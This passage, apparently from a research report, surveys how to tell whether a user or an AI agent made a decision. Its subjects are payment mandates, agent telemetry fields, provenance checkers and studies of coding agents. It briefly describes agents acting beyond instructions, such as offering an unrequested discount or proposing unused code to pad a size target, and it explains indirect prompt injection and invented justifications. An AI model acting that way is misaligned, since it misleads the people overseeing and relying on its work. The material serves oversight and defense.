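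A sample of 14 can reveal a large difference, particularly when everybody tries both tools, but it is too small to measure that difference precisely. The researchers estimated that wrong descriptions were 79% less likely with Aporia (95% confidence interval 45% to 92%). The averages amount to roughly 7 wrong policies with Aporia and 18 with the other tool across the whole group, so two or three careless participants could account for much of the gap. The statistical model adjusted for the task and the order, but the researchers list no adjustment for differences between people, so the real uncertainty may be wider. For the behaviours that nobody described, the interval runs from a 60% fall to a 12% rise, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or none, and only a bigger study could settle the question.

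The study also shows that questions can tire people. In early trials, too many questions at once overwhelmed participants and too few left them idle, so Aporia shows five. It switched from open questions to yes-or-no ones because writing out every answer was too much work. Still, some participants found questions irrelevant or too obvious, and one admitted "just kind of clicking yes" on several. The Decision Bank doesn't distinguish those answers from ones that other participants thought hard about.

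Participants did not rate Aporia as significantly more demanding than Claude Code, even though they answered far more questions. Several found it easier because they no longer had to identify the decisions themselves. It is doubtful that they would still feel that way after a full day of questions, and a 25-minute task is too short to test this.

### A decision log that people and agents share

Aporia's bank covers one programmer in one session. GitLab, which makes software for storing code and planning work, has been designing a log that would last longer and have many contributors. In the design described in *Decision log* (2026), the log belongs to a work item, such as a planned feature. Each entry has a description, an author, a date, a status of "pending" or "decided", and sometimes a person assigned to it. People can add open questions, and assigning one to a colleague puts it on that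 colleague's to-do list. When a discussion in the comments reaches a conclusion, somebody can click a button to save the result to the log. Agents can also add entries, and they read the log before they draft a plan. In April 2026 GitLab was still working on the design and had not decided how to store the entries.

The "pending" status helps with attribution because it shows that people knew a question was open before anyone answered it. But whoever writes an entry may not have made the decision. If an agent writes "refunds exclude delivery", a reader can't tell whether the agent chose this or recorded what a manager had said. Entries also have no field for the alternatives.

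If agents both write and read the log, there is also a risk that one agent might record its own choice and another might later read it as the team's decision. After a few rounds, nobody would know that no person had ever considered the question. A separate field recording who decided would prevent this, provided that the software, rather than the agent, filled it in whenever a person clicked a button.

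### Signed payment mandates

The strictest records of what a user specified come from online shopping, where a customer may later dispute a purchase and the merchant and bank will want proof. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides that proof with mandates, digital documents that authorise an agent to buy something. Each mandate has a cryptographic signature, which anyone can check with the signer's public key and which no longer matches if someone alters the document.

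AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has one mandate for what to buy and another for how to pay. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets out the user's limits, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, in the user's absence, the process has five steps:

1. The agent tells the user what it understands the task to be, and drafts the open mandates.
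2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, displays the limits. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart with its own key, and sends them off together with the open ones.
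5. The merchant and the payment companies check, again with ordinary code, that the purchase is within the limits.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which the open mandate allows one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one particular pair of socks. A cart with the socks and either the red or the blue shoes passes the check. A cart with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one without the socks. If the agent buys the blue shoes, the open mandate shows that the user specified the socks and left the shoe colour open, and the closed mandate shows that the agent chose blue. A program can find the agent's choice by comparing the two mandates, which none of the other methods allows.

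This works only to the extent that the open mandate reflects what the user specified. The agent drafts the mandate's contents, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. A user might ask for "comfortable shoes" and then sign a mandate that lists two styles the agent picked out of fifty. The signature would make it look as if the user had specified both styles. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The budget translates directly into a limit. But AP2 defines only lists of merchants and lists of items as limits on what the agent may buy, so the agent has to decide which seats count as close unless a developer adds a new kind of limit. Anyone who wants to know who made that decision needs the original request as well as the mandate.

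The separation also disappears when the user is present at the checkout, because the user then signs the closed mandate directly and there may be no open mandate to compare it with. The signature proves that the user accepted the blue shoes, but it doesn't show who chose them. This may become the more common arrangement. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, while only 37% would let them authorise payments.

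AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign an open mandate with its own key on the user's behalf. The proof then depends on trusting that company, which would be a problem in a dispute between the company and the user.

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a companion to AP2. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the cardholder's instructions and the resulting purchase. Each party sees only the details it needs, so the merchant does not have to see everything the bank sees. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (an industry group that sets standards for passwordless sign-in), AP2 defines how to create and share the user's intent, and Verifiable Intent defines how to prove it.

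Both are early versions. Google released AP2 0.2, which added support for purchases made in the user's absence, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is a version 0.1 draft. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using the two as the starting point for its own payment standards, and has set up another working group whose tasks include clearly distinguishing actions initiated by users from those initiated by agents. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS, the framework would let the companies involved in a payment register what a consumer had authorised and look it up before, during and after the transaction.

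*Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026), a draft from a single software project, extends signed limits beyond shopping to an agent's tool calls in general. An employee at Ms Ortiz's shop could sign a limit of $100 per refund, and a program could check every refund against it. Such limits suit amounts, names and dates, but they seem hard to write for the tone of an apology.

### When instructions change during a run

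All these methods record the instructions at one moment, but users change their minds. If the employee types "no discounts" after the agent has emailed Ms Ortiz to offer the voucher, offering it was still a discretionary choice. A record that replaced the old instructions with the new ones would make the offer look like disobedience. Software should therefore add each new instruction with its time and keep the old ones, so that a reader can judge each action by the instructions in force at the time.

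The record needs both the time the user sent a message and the time it reached the model. A message that the employee sends at 10:02 may not reach the model until 10:04, when the current tool call finishes. If the agent sends an email at 10:03 that contradicts the message, it could not have known the employee's latest wishes. Having both times lets an investigator distinguish this case from one where the agent read the message and ignored it.

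Three of the 14 programmers in the Aporia study struggled to change direction partway through because the tool had limited support for revising a goal. Some participants suggested a history of goals that would show how their intentions had developed. Aporia also sometimes found mistakes in the tests it had written for a decision, but left them alone to avoid tampering with what the user wanted. However, a faulty test misstates the user's decision until it is corrected. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that the tool ask the programmer about the mistake as a new question.

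A signed mandate is harder to change, since any edit breaks the signature. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* also allows a mandate to be revoked, which invalidates it immediately, with no allowance for differences between clocks. If a merchant is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs, AP2 lets it bring the user back to confirm.

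Facts can change after a user gives instructions. A draft by individual contributors on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, points out that Verifiable Intent's limits cover things like merchants, items, amounts and budgets, but do not tie an action to the state of the world when the agent acts. Suppose a user authorises two tickets for a concert, and the organiser then moves it to a date when the user is away. The purchase could still pass every check. The mandate would correctly show that the user had specified those tickets, but the agent would have chosen to go ahead after the date changed.

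## Logging actions, approvals and authorship with existing tools

An investigator needs a record of the agent's actions to compare with the user's recorded instructions. Most agent software can already export one. Some tools record tool calls and permissions, while others record effects on the machine or the origin of lines of code. These records help show who made a decision, but several of their fields are easy to mistake for a direct answer.

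### OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for agents

Engineers can attach any attribute to a span, so two teams may record the same thing under different names. OpenTelemetry tries to prevent this with semantic conventions, which are agreed names for common operations and their attributes. The database company Greptime (2026) points out that ordinary tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent.

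OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the missing names. An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. The `invoke_agent` span must include the operation name and the model provider. It should also include the agent's name and version, the conversation ID and the requested model, if available. Ms Ortiz's refund would appear as one `invoke_agent` span, with `execute_tool` spans beneath it for the customer search, the refund and the email.

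The conventions also cover instructions, with one attribute for the system prompt and another for the messages the model received. Both are opt-in, so software can leave them out and still comply. Greptime notes that even the most mature add-on for recording model calls doesn't capture prompts or responses until a developer turns this on.

Each recorded message has a role, such as "user", but the role only marks the message's place in the conversation and doesn't reliably identify who wrote it. When an agent delegates work, the "user" message that the subagent receives usually comes from the main agent. Another attribute records the identifier of a data source. No attribute links an argument in a tool call to the message, instruction or data that supplied it, so even when the software records everything, a reader has to compare the argument with those possible sources.

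The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old page, directs readers to a separate repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the move took place in June 2026 so that the conventions could develop on their own schedule. As of August 21, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names as the default and offer the new ones as an option. A company that runs two agents may therefore get logs in two vocabularies.

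### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code can export its activity in OpenTelemetry's format, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents each field. The export is off by default. When it is on, Claude Code logs a `user_prompt` event when the user submits a prompt, an `api_request` event for each request to the model, a `tool_decision` event when a tool call gets or fails to get permission, and a `tool_result` event when a tool finishes.

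Two identifiers connect these events:

- `prompt.id` is the same for a user's prompt and for everything that follows until the next prompt.
- `tool_use_id` is unique to one tool call, and appears in both its permission event and its result.

An investigator can use `prompt.id` to collect everything the agent did after a particular prompt. But calls the user asked for have the same value as calls the agent thought of itself. The prompt may also not be the one that specified the work. If Nikos describes a feature in one prompt and then types "carry on", the calls that follow have the `prompt.id` of "carry on".

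By default, Claude Code logs the length of each prompt but not its text, and it leaves out the model's responses and the arguments of tool calls. Anthropic warns that arguments can contain sensitive values, so this default is sensible for privacy, but an investigator needs the missing text to tell which decisions the user specified and which the agent made itself. Separate settings add the prompts, responses and arguments to the log. In the event log, Claude Code shortens most arguments longer than 512 characters but records shell commands in full. Another setting exports every request to the model in full, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking even from these requests.

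A developer's machine also holds a transcript of each session, and identifiers in the log match entries in the transcript. If nobody had turned on prompt logging, an investigator could still find the prompts there. However, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and their format can change with any release.

Events normally include the email address of the person who signed in. Claude Code has no account of its own, so every file edit and command appears under the developer who started the session. This helps with accountability because it identifies someone to ask about the work. But an auditor who searches for a developer's actions will also find those the agent chose without telling the developer.

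A few fields provide evidence of who chose something. When Claude Code uses a skill, which is a saved set of instructions for some kind of task, the `skill_activated` event directly records whether the user typed the command, Claude started the skill, or another skill called it. Another event shows that the user's prompt pointed to a file, but omits the file's name. Traces can also include the identifiers of the subagent that made a call and the agent that started it, which helps an investigator work out which agent delegated a task.

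### Who permitted a tool call

The field that most resembles an answer to "who decided?" is `source`, in the `tool_decision` event. It has six possible values:

| Value | How the call got or failed to get permission |
|---|---|
| `config` | Claude Code settled it without asking, or the request for permission failed |
| `hook` | A hook, which is a program or other check that runs at set points such as before a tool call, returned the decision |
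| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes" and told Claude Code not to ask again |
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes", either once or for the rest of the session |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the question without answering, which counts as a refusal |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" |

All six values concern permission. Suppose a user tells the agent to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to delete a folder of old test data. The user clicks "Yes", and the event records `user_temporary`. If the user had named that folder and asked the agent to delete it, the event would have been the same. If a rule had allowed the deletion, the event would have recorded `config` in both cases. The field doesn't show who had the idea, and clicking "Yes" doesn't make it the user's, as the earlier discussion of approval concluded.

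Even as a record of permission, `config` is vague. It can mean that the call was allowed by a project setting, a rule in the user's own settings, a company policy, a command-line option, the current permission mode or a grant from earlier in the session, or that the tool is inherently safe. Claude Code doesn't record which of these applied, so the person who gave permission could be Nikos, his employer's administrator or a colleague who set up the project. An investigator can narrow this down with the `permission_mode_changed` event, which shows when the session's permission mode changed and often what caused the change. To identify a rule, though, the investigator needs copies of the settings from that day.

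The values also depend on how the session ran. In an ordinary interactive session, `user_permanent` appears once, when the user clicks, and later calls under the same rule appear as `config`. When another program runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard, those later calls also appear as `user_permanent`, and a call that a saved rule blocks appears as `user_reject`. The log of an overnight job could therefore contain hundreds of entries labeled as user decisions, even though the user was asleep when they were recorded. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also recorded some failed permission requests as `user_reject`, so a reader also needs to know the version.

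The software that gives permission can rewrite a call's arguments before the tool runs, so the arguments in `tool_decision` and `tool_result` may differ. A difference would show that the agent did not supply the final value. Claude Code's traces, still in beta, also record how long each call waited for permission. If a forty-line email was approved in half a second, that is good evidence that nobody read it, but a ten-minute wait may only mean that the user was away.

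### How Codex compares

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar but less detailed log. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the log export is off by default, and Codex redacts prompt text unless somebody sets `log_user_prompt` to true. Its `codex.tool_decision` event records whether a call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. The `codex.conversation_starts` event records the session's approval policy, which gives a reader some idea of what "configuration" meant in that session.

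Codex can also send permission requests to another model. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, explains that a subagent receives the planned action and the recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. The user or the company turned the reviewer on, but a model judged the particular action, so neither "configuration" nor "user" describes the approval well. That model also has to consider what the user authorised, which is close to asking what the user specified. Its reasons would be worth saving with the approval.

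OpenAI's rules for Codex can include a written justification, for example that a rule lets engineers inspect code changes without editing them. This would make `config` more informative if the event named the matching rule, because a reader could then look up both the rule and the reason for it.

OpenAI says its security team also uses these logs to work out why Codex acted and what the user intended. Traditional security logs mostly show events such as a process starting, a file changing or a program trying to open a network connection. When an alert reports something unusual, an AI agent at OpenAI reads the original request, the tool calls, the approvals, the results and any network decisions. Its analysis is meant to help the security team distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from real threats. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the analysis is right. Its sample configuration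 turns on prompt logging, which the agent needs to compare what Codex did with what the user asked for.

### Tracing products and the Model Context Protocol

Many companies send their agents' logs to a separate product that stores and displays them. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, compared several of these products from their documentation:

- LangSmith arranges a trace as a set of nested "runs".
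- Langfuse records typed observations and can draw a graph of the agent's work from their types and nesting.
- Phoenix, made by Arize, traces model calls, searches for information, tool calls and the developer's own code.

These products work well for debugging, because an engineer can open a failed run and read the steps in order. But they can display only what the agent's software sends. Langfuse can take in traces from Codex, but it advises users to keep prompt logging off unless their security and privacy policies explicitly allow it. Grafana Labs also has prompt logging off in its sample configuration for Codex. Honeycomb's display of agent runs requires agent spans to include a conversation identifier, the agent's name and the type of operation. Those three fields are enough to group the steps of Ms Ortiz's refund, but they don't record what the employee wanted.

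A developer could add an attribute that records which of the six sources listed earlier each important argument came from, but the agent's software seldom has information about where the model got a value.

Traces can also break where an agent calls a tool that somebody else runs. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The agent's software is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. Wong and Chen note that in another product, W&B Weave, operations on both sides can appear separately instead of as one continuous trace. To join them, the client has to pass on the trace's identifier, and the server has to keep it.

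If the shop's payment server doesn't keep the identifier, an investigator must match the agent's call to the server's record by time and amount, which may fail if two customers got $80 back in the same minute. The server may also determine details that the agent left unspecified. For example, it might split a refund between a card and a gift voucher because Ms Ortiz had paid with both. Only the server's log would show that the split came from the server and not the agent.

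Claude Code can send the identifier to MCP servers that it reaches over HTTP, once someone turns on its tracing feature. By default, it does so only when it connects directly to Anthropic's service, because some intermediate servers reject headers they don't recognise.

### Watching the machine as well as the agent

All the logs described so far depend on the agent's software to report its own activity. Wong and Chen built ExecWeave to check such reports against what the operating system records. They point out that an agent's log may contain a shell command that never ran. A command that did run may also start other programs, which may change files that do not appear in the agent's log.

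Suppose a user asks only for a tidier project, and an agent writes and runs a script called "cleanup" that deletes 300 files. The agent's log may show a single tool call, while operating system records show the individual deletions. The list of deleted files is then the best available record of how the agent interpreted the request. However, the operating system records don't show which agent ran the script or why. Several agents may be running commands at once, and two of them may use the same program.

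ExecWeave therefore collects both kinds of evidence and tries to match them:

1. It takes a command from the agent's log and notes when the agent issued it.
2. It looks for processes that started soon afterwards, within three seconds by default, and whose program name or arguments fit the command.
3. If exactly one process fits, it links the two, and marks the link as inferred and not as proof of cause.
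4. If none or several fit, it makes no link.

The last rule reflects Wong and Chen's view that, for accountability, a false attribution can do more damage than leaving the source unknown, because it may blame one agent for what another did. The rule is only a partial safeguard. In their tests on artificial logs, ExecWeave made no link when several processes fitted, but when the right process was missing from the data and one wrong process fitted, it linked the command to the wrong one. This could happen in practice because the version that works on all major operating systems takes periodic snapshots and can miss a process that starts and ends between them.

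Watching the machine this way also slowed it down. In tests with three fixed workloads on Linux, the median increase in running time ranged from 62.3% to 408.8%, so a ten-minute job would take between 16 and 51 minutes. A company might accept this for an investigation or a few sensitive tasks, but probably not for everyday work. Only one complete run used a real agent, so there is little evidence yet of how well the matching works in practice.

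ExecWeave can help establish what an agent's commands did, but not whether the user wanted it. Its practice of marking inferred links would still be useful in a record of who made each decision. Each entry could show whether software recorded the user selecting an option or someone later inferred the source from the prompt. The first kind of entry would deserve more trust, even though both might name the user.

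### Labels on lines of code

Programmers have another way to record who did what, since version control systems such as Git keep the history of every line. Git normally records the person who committed a change, even if an agent wrote it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of a coding tool, adds a record of which lines came from AI. It has four labels:

- "Human" is for code that a developer wrote directly.
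- "AI" is for code that a model generated.
- "Mixed" is for AI output that a person edited, or a person's code that an AI edited.
- "Unknown" is for code whose origin nobody can determine.

A record lists a file, ranges of lines in it and the label for each range. It can also include the model's name, a link to the conversation that produced the code, and a hash of the code, which lets the label follow the code if somebody moves it to another file. To find out who wrote line 50, a programmer uses Git to find the change that last touched the line, then finds the range containing it in that change's record. If an agent writes a script that generates the code, the specification still attributes the code to the agent.

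Whoever wrote a line of code often didn't make the decision behind it. If Nikos explicitly asks for double-blind review and the agent writes the code, the lines are labelled "AI", although the decision was his. If the agent recommends single-blind review and Nikos writes the code himself, the label is "human". In the original story, the agent left the authors' names visible by changing nothing, so there were no new lines to label.

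The label "mixed" loses even more information. Suppose a model writes a login function that hashes passwords with MD5, and a programmer then renames a variable in it. The function is now labeled "mixed", and a security auditor might infer that a person had considered the choice of hash.

The link to the conversation is more useful than the label for finding out who made a decision, because the conversation should include the user's request. But the link is optional, and the shortest valid record contains only a file, a range of lines and the label "AI". The Agent Trace specification also leaves storage to each tool, so the conversation may no longer exist when somebody needs it. Cursor says Agent Trace does not track legal ownership, and the specification has no field for who made a decision.

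### How 18 pairs of students labelled their work

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a course in which 18 pairs of students had one week in autumn 2026 to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. The students had to write a specification for each part before its code, and save every prompt. They also had to put two labels on each commit (a saved set of changes). "Agent:" named the tool that produced the change, or "none" for handwritten code, and "Spec:" named the specification that the change carried out.

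The method was supposed to leave the decisions to the students, who would own the specifications that the agents turned into code. But commits attributed to agents added 69% of the 277 specifications. One in seven specifications was added in the same commit as the code it described, so the commit history can't show that the specification came first. Only 39% of the added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing specification.

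The 69% measures who committed the files, not the agents' share of the decisions. A student who dictated every requirement and let the agent type them up would get the same label as one who typed "write the spec". The researchers also warn that commits without a label may have come from agents. The saved prompts suggest that many students left a lot to the agents. The median prompt had 15 words, and 13% had three or fewer, such as "continue". Some specifications came from a prompt of only a few words, which can't have settled much of the content.

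Pinto and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the 36 students. On average, they credited themselves with half of the ideas but a fifth of the code. How much code they reported writing was not associated with what their commits declared. This fits the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, in which people often claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own. But the commit labels could also be wrong, since students filled them in under a deadline and did not always follow the rules. In one project, Codex made all ten commits under its own name, so the history doesn't show which student directed it.

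The way teams met the size target shows more clearly why labels need prompts beside them. Three teams reached 100,000 lines, all by adding generated code that their applications never used. In one team, the agent had proposed this. The researchers found that out by locating the commit that introduced the padding and searching the saved sessions for the prompts behind it. An "Agent:" label would have been the same whether the student or the agent had thought of it. Such searches depend on complete records, but only 48% of the agents' commits fell within two hours of a saved session.

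One team also rewrote its project's history to make its specifications look older than they were. The researchers could detect this because GitHub, which hosted the projects, keeps its own record of such rewrites. The team could have escaped notice if it had also controlled the only record of changes to the history, which is one reason to use tamper-evident logs for settling disputes.

These were students with a tight deadline and a target that rewarded quantity, and only 21% had let an agent carry out tasks by itself before. Professionals may well write more of their own specifications, but their commit labels still wouldn't show whether an agent's file contained a person's decisions.

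### The trace of Ms Ortiz's refund

Suppose the shop's agent produces the same events as Claude Code and reaches the shop's systems through MCP. The shop's settings let it look up customers and issue refunds without approval, but the employee must approve each email. The table shows the log it would leave. Each row after the first combines the permission for a call with its result.

| Time | Log with default settings | Added by logging prompts and tool details |
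|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | User prompt, 54 characters | "Refund Ms Ortiz for the damaged lamp and write to her." |
| 10:00:05 | `mcp_tool`, accept, `config`, success | Customer search for "Ortiz" |
| 10:00:09 | `mcp_tool`, accept, `config`, success | Order lookup for account 20417 |
| 10:00:15 | `mcp_tool`, accept, `config`, success | Refund of $80 to the customer's card |
| 10:00:48 | `mcp_tool`, accept, `user_temporary`, success | Email to Ms Ortiz, with a long text cut short |

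Every event also has the employee's email address and the same `prompt.id`. With the default settings, an auditor can see that the employee typed 54 characters, that the agent then made four successful calls, and that the employee approved the last one. Claude Code logs `mcp_tool` in place of the names of tools on servers that users have added, so the auditor can't tell that the agent paid out any money.

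The second column adds much more, but it may still omit the voucher. If the email begins with a long apology and ends with the offer, the 512-character limit could cut off the offer. To keep the full text, the shop would also have to turn on tracing and the separate setting for tool content. The auditor could then see that the email offered 10% off and that the employee's request had not mentioned a discount.

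This is still not enough to attribute the voucher to the agent, because the shop's standing instructions might require one for every damaged item. If the shop had saved the full requests to the model, the auditor could check the system prompt in them. The requests also include the results of earlier tool calls, where the auditor would find the $6 delivery charge and realise that the agent could have refunded $86.

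With every setting on, a careful reader could therefore work out the source of every item in the refund table. But the log doesn't record any of these sources directly. A hurried reader could easily misattribute the voucher, because the only entry that mentions it has the value `user_temporary`, which might suggest that the employee had offered it.

### Which questions each tool answers

Research systems have gaps of their own. In their survey, Wang and colleagues identify three:

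- Few systems combine a detailed record of where things came from with several uses of it, such as debugging, safety checks and audits.
- No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance.
- Few works report traces that reveal tampering or that come with proof of their origin.

The second gap means a company choosing between tools can't look up how reliably each one connects a result to everything that contributed to it. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from fifteen starting points and had no independent second reader, so they may have missed some systems. They also suggest classifying each recorded link by how it was produced, which earlier surveys had not done. For attribution, this would help distinguish a click that software recorded from an explanation that the agent wrote about itself.

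The table below shows which questions each tool can help answer. "Optional" means the tool can store the information, but only if someone turns on that feature or supplies the information.

| Tool | What happened? | Who permitted it? | What did the user ask for? | Who made the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent runs, model calls and tool calls | No standard field | Optional | No standard field |
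| Claude Code | Tool calls; arguments are optional | A setting, a hook or the user, but not which setting | Optional | Recorded only for starting a skill |
| Codex | Tool calls and part of their output | The configuration or the user | Optional | No field |
| LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix | Whatever the agent's software sends | Optional | Optional | Only if a developer adds a field |
| ExecWeave | Tool calls, processes, file changes and network connections | Not covered | Optional | Not covered |
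| Agent Trace | Which lines came from a person or a model | Not covered | Optional, through a link to the conversation | Not covered |
| Students' commit labels | Which tool produced each commit | Not covered | In the linked specification, which an agent may have written | Not covered |

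## Tracing each tool call back to its source

A complete log may hold all the evidence about where a value in a tool call came from, but someone still has to compare that value with the request, the standing instructions and the results of earlier calls. Software can now do much of this comparison, usually just before the tool runs. Most of this software comes from security researchers trying to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or email. Their programs have to distinguish calls that serve the user's request from calls caused by someone else's text. A record of decisions needs this distinction too, but it also has to separate the user's decisions from the agent's own.

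*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and other papers trace a tool call to its source by comparing the call with what the agent had read. Asking the agent why it made the call would be easier, but *AttriGuard* warns against relying on the answer, because a model that has fallen for an attack can invent a reason that makes the call look like part of the user's task.

### Checking the tool, the arguments and the reading

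ProvenanceGuard is a program meant to catch agents that misread a request when no attacker is involved. It compares each proposed call with the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, and earlier calls and their results. It stops the call if it finds no support for the tool, for one of the arguments, or for the agent's reading of the request.

The condition for the tool is:

```
ToolProven(t, q, D)  ≜  ∃ d ∈ D, s ∈ S :
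    SpecifiedBy(t, d) ∧ ContributeTo(s, q) ∧ RelevantTo(d, s)
```

Here *t* is the tool, *q* is the request, *D* is the set of tool descriptions, and *S* is the set of subtasks, each small enough for one call. The tool must have a description *d* and, as described, must suit at least one subtask *s* that would help with the request.

Suppose a user types "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent proposes a call to `money_transfer`. The tool has a description, so the call meets the first part of the condition. The tool is suited to the subtask of sending money to Daniel, but that subtask doesn't help get money from him. No subtask meets both of the other parts, so the call has no support.

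ProvenanceGuard checks whether each argument's value could follow from the request or from earlier results. If the user said $30 and the agent entered $300, neither source supports the value. The value doesn't have to appear word for word, so ProvenanceGuard accepts $1,700 as the amount when a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. It exempts "generative" arguments, such as the body of an email, because the agent is supposed to compose those itself.

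A call can pass both checks and still be a guess. If the user says only "handle it" about a payment request, the context supports either paying or declining. ProvenanceGuard therefore also requires that no different call would pass the same checks for that subtask. This test is close to the definition of a discretionary choice, which also depends on whether the instructions left an alternative open. A call that fails this test is a good candidate for the record, even if the software then lets it run.

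A language model makes most of these judgements. When the model looks for alternatives, its input leaves out the proposed call, so it can't simply find reasons to approve that call. ProvenanceGuard skips tools that only read information and relies on developers to say which tools those are.

ProvenanceGuard also takes the subtask from the agent's own plan, which saves time and avoids rejecting good calls over a difference in wording. But it then tests only whether the tool suits the planned subtask, not whether the subtask serves the request. If the agent's plan includes "send Daniel $30", the transfer tool suits the plan, and the mistake in the worked example could get through. She and colleagues acknowledge that a call can fit a plan that is itself wrong. ProvenanceGuard therefore relies partly on the agent's account of what it was trying to do, even though it doesn't require the agent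 to justify its call.

### How often ProvenanceGuard was right

She and her colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on recorded runs from two benchmarks, with 11 models as the judge. They chose Agent-SafetyBench tasks whose requests lacked necessary information. GPT-5 carried out the tasks, and two of the researchers marked the runs in which it had acted without support. WorkBench lists the correct actions for each task, so they could pick out the runs in which GPT-4 had done something else.

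The paper compares ProvenanceGuard with two simpler methods: asking the model directly whether the call is misaligned, and putting the questions about sources into a single prompt. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

| Runs | Direct question | Single prompt about sources | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 misaligned, Agent-SafetyBench: missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| 62 misaligned, WorkBench: missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
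| 34 aligned, Agent-SafetyBench: stopped | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| 326 successful, WorkBench: stopped | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Much of the improvement came from making the model look for sources at all. The single prompt alone removed most of the misses on Agent-SafetyBench, and on WorkBench it removed nearly as many as ProvenanceGuard did. The separate stages helped most with vague requests and also made the judge much less likely to stop successful runs.

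It is unclear whether ProvenanceGuard interrupts good runs more often than a direct question does. The two rates on aligned runs amount to about five and four runs, and She and colleagues warn against reading much into the lack of a significant difference. The stops on WorkBench's successful runs are also hard to interpret, because an agent can guess what a vague request means and happen to do what the benchmark expects. In a record of decisions, a lucky guess is still the agent's choice, so some of those stops may have been correct.

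The results depend heavily on the judge model. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3% of the misaligned runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 51% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With GPT-5 it missed 7.4%, while the direct question missed 2.3%, so a strong judge may gain little from the extra stages on ordinary tasks. A judge may also share the agent's habits. If both models learned from similar text that a polite apology comes with a discount, the judge is less likely to notice that nobody asked for the discount.

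The test runs were only about two steps long. Neither benchmark included the agent's plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them after seeing the calls, and some of its plans may fit the calls better than the real ones did. The evaluation also scored only the verdict on each run, not whether the judge had named the right evidence for each value. A record would keep that evidence.

The checks took an average of 3.6 model calls and cost about one cent per case. They added 2.9 seconds with the fastest model timed and 7.5 seconds with a self-hosted one. That delay seems reasonable for a refund, but it would be slow for a coding agent that edits hundreds of files.

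### Following a value through a run

A single tool call often draws on several sources. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The web page should determine the body of the email but not who receives it. One label on the whole call can't record that difference, so the paper's program, PACT, labels each argument. It gives the argument a role, such as target, command or content, and lists the sources that went into its value. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps both lists of sources and takes the lower of the two values' trust levels.

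PACT carries these lists from one call to the next. When Fan and colleagues turned this off in a controlled test, PACT's security score fell from 100% to 80%, because outside text could lose its label when it passed through another tool. For example, suppose the agent takes the new bank account number from the supplier's email, described in an earlier section, saves it in the shop's address book and reads it back the next day. A program that checks only the latest source will name the address book as the source. Under a rule in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a value from outside text doesn't count as coming from a more trusted source just because it appears again later in the run. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend that a record link sources, arguments, outputs and whatever later uses those outputs in a single chain.

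Finding the source of a value is difficult because a model's output doesn't show where the value came from. PACT looks for an exact match, then applies rules for common changes of form, and uses a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time. That may be tolerable for security, since PACT treats doubtful values as untrusted. But a record with nearly a quarter of its sources wrong would be of little use in a dispute about who chose a bank account, unless it also showed how the software had found each source.

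*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reduces the guesswork by setting the permitted sources before the agent starts. A separate model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, but no outside content, and assigns each argument one of three rules: the request or a trusted record must state the value exactly, the value must come from the output of a named tool, or the agent may choose it freely. An ordinary program then checks every call against these rules. The arguments under the third rule amount to an advance list of the fields the agent will fill itself. ToolFence allows this only for arguments that carry no authority, so the list should never include a recipient or an amount.

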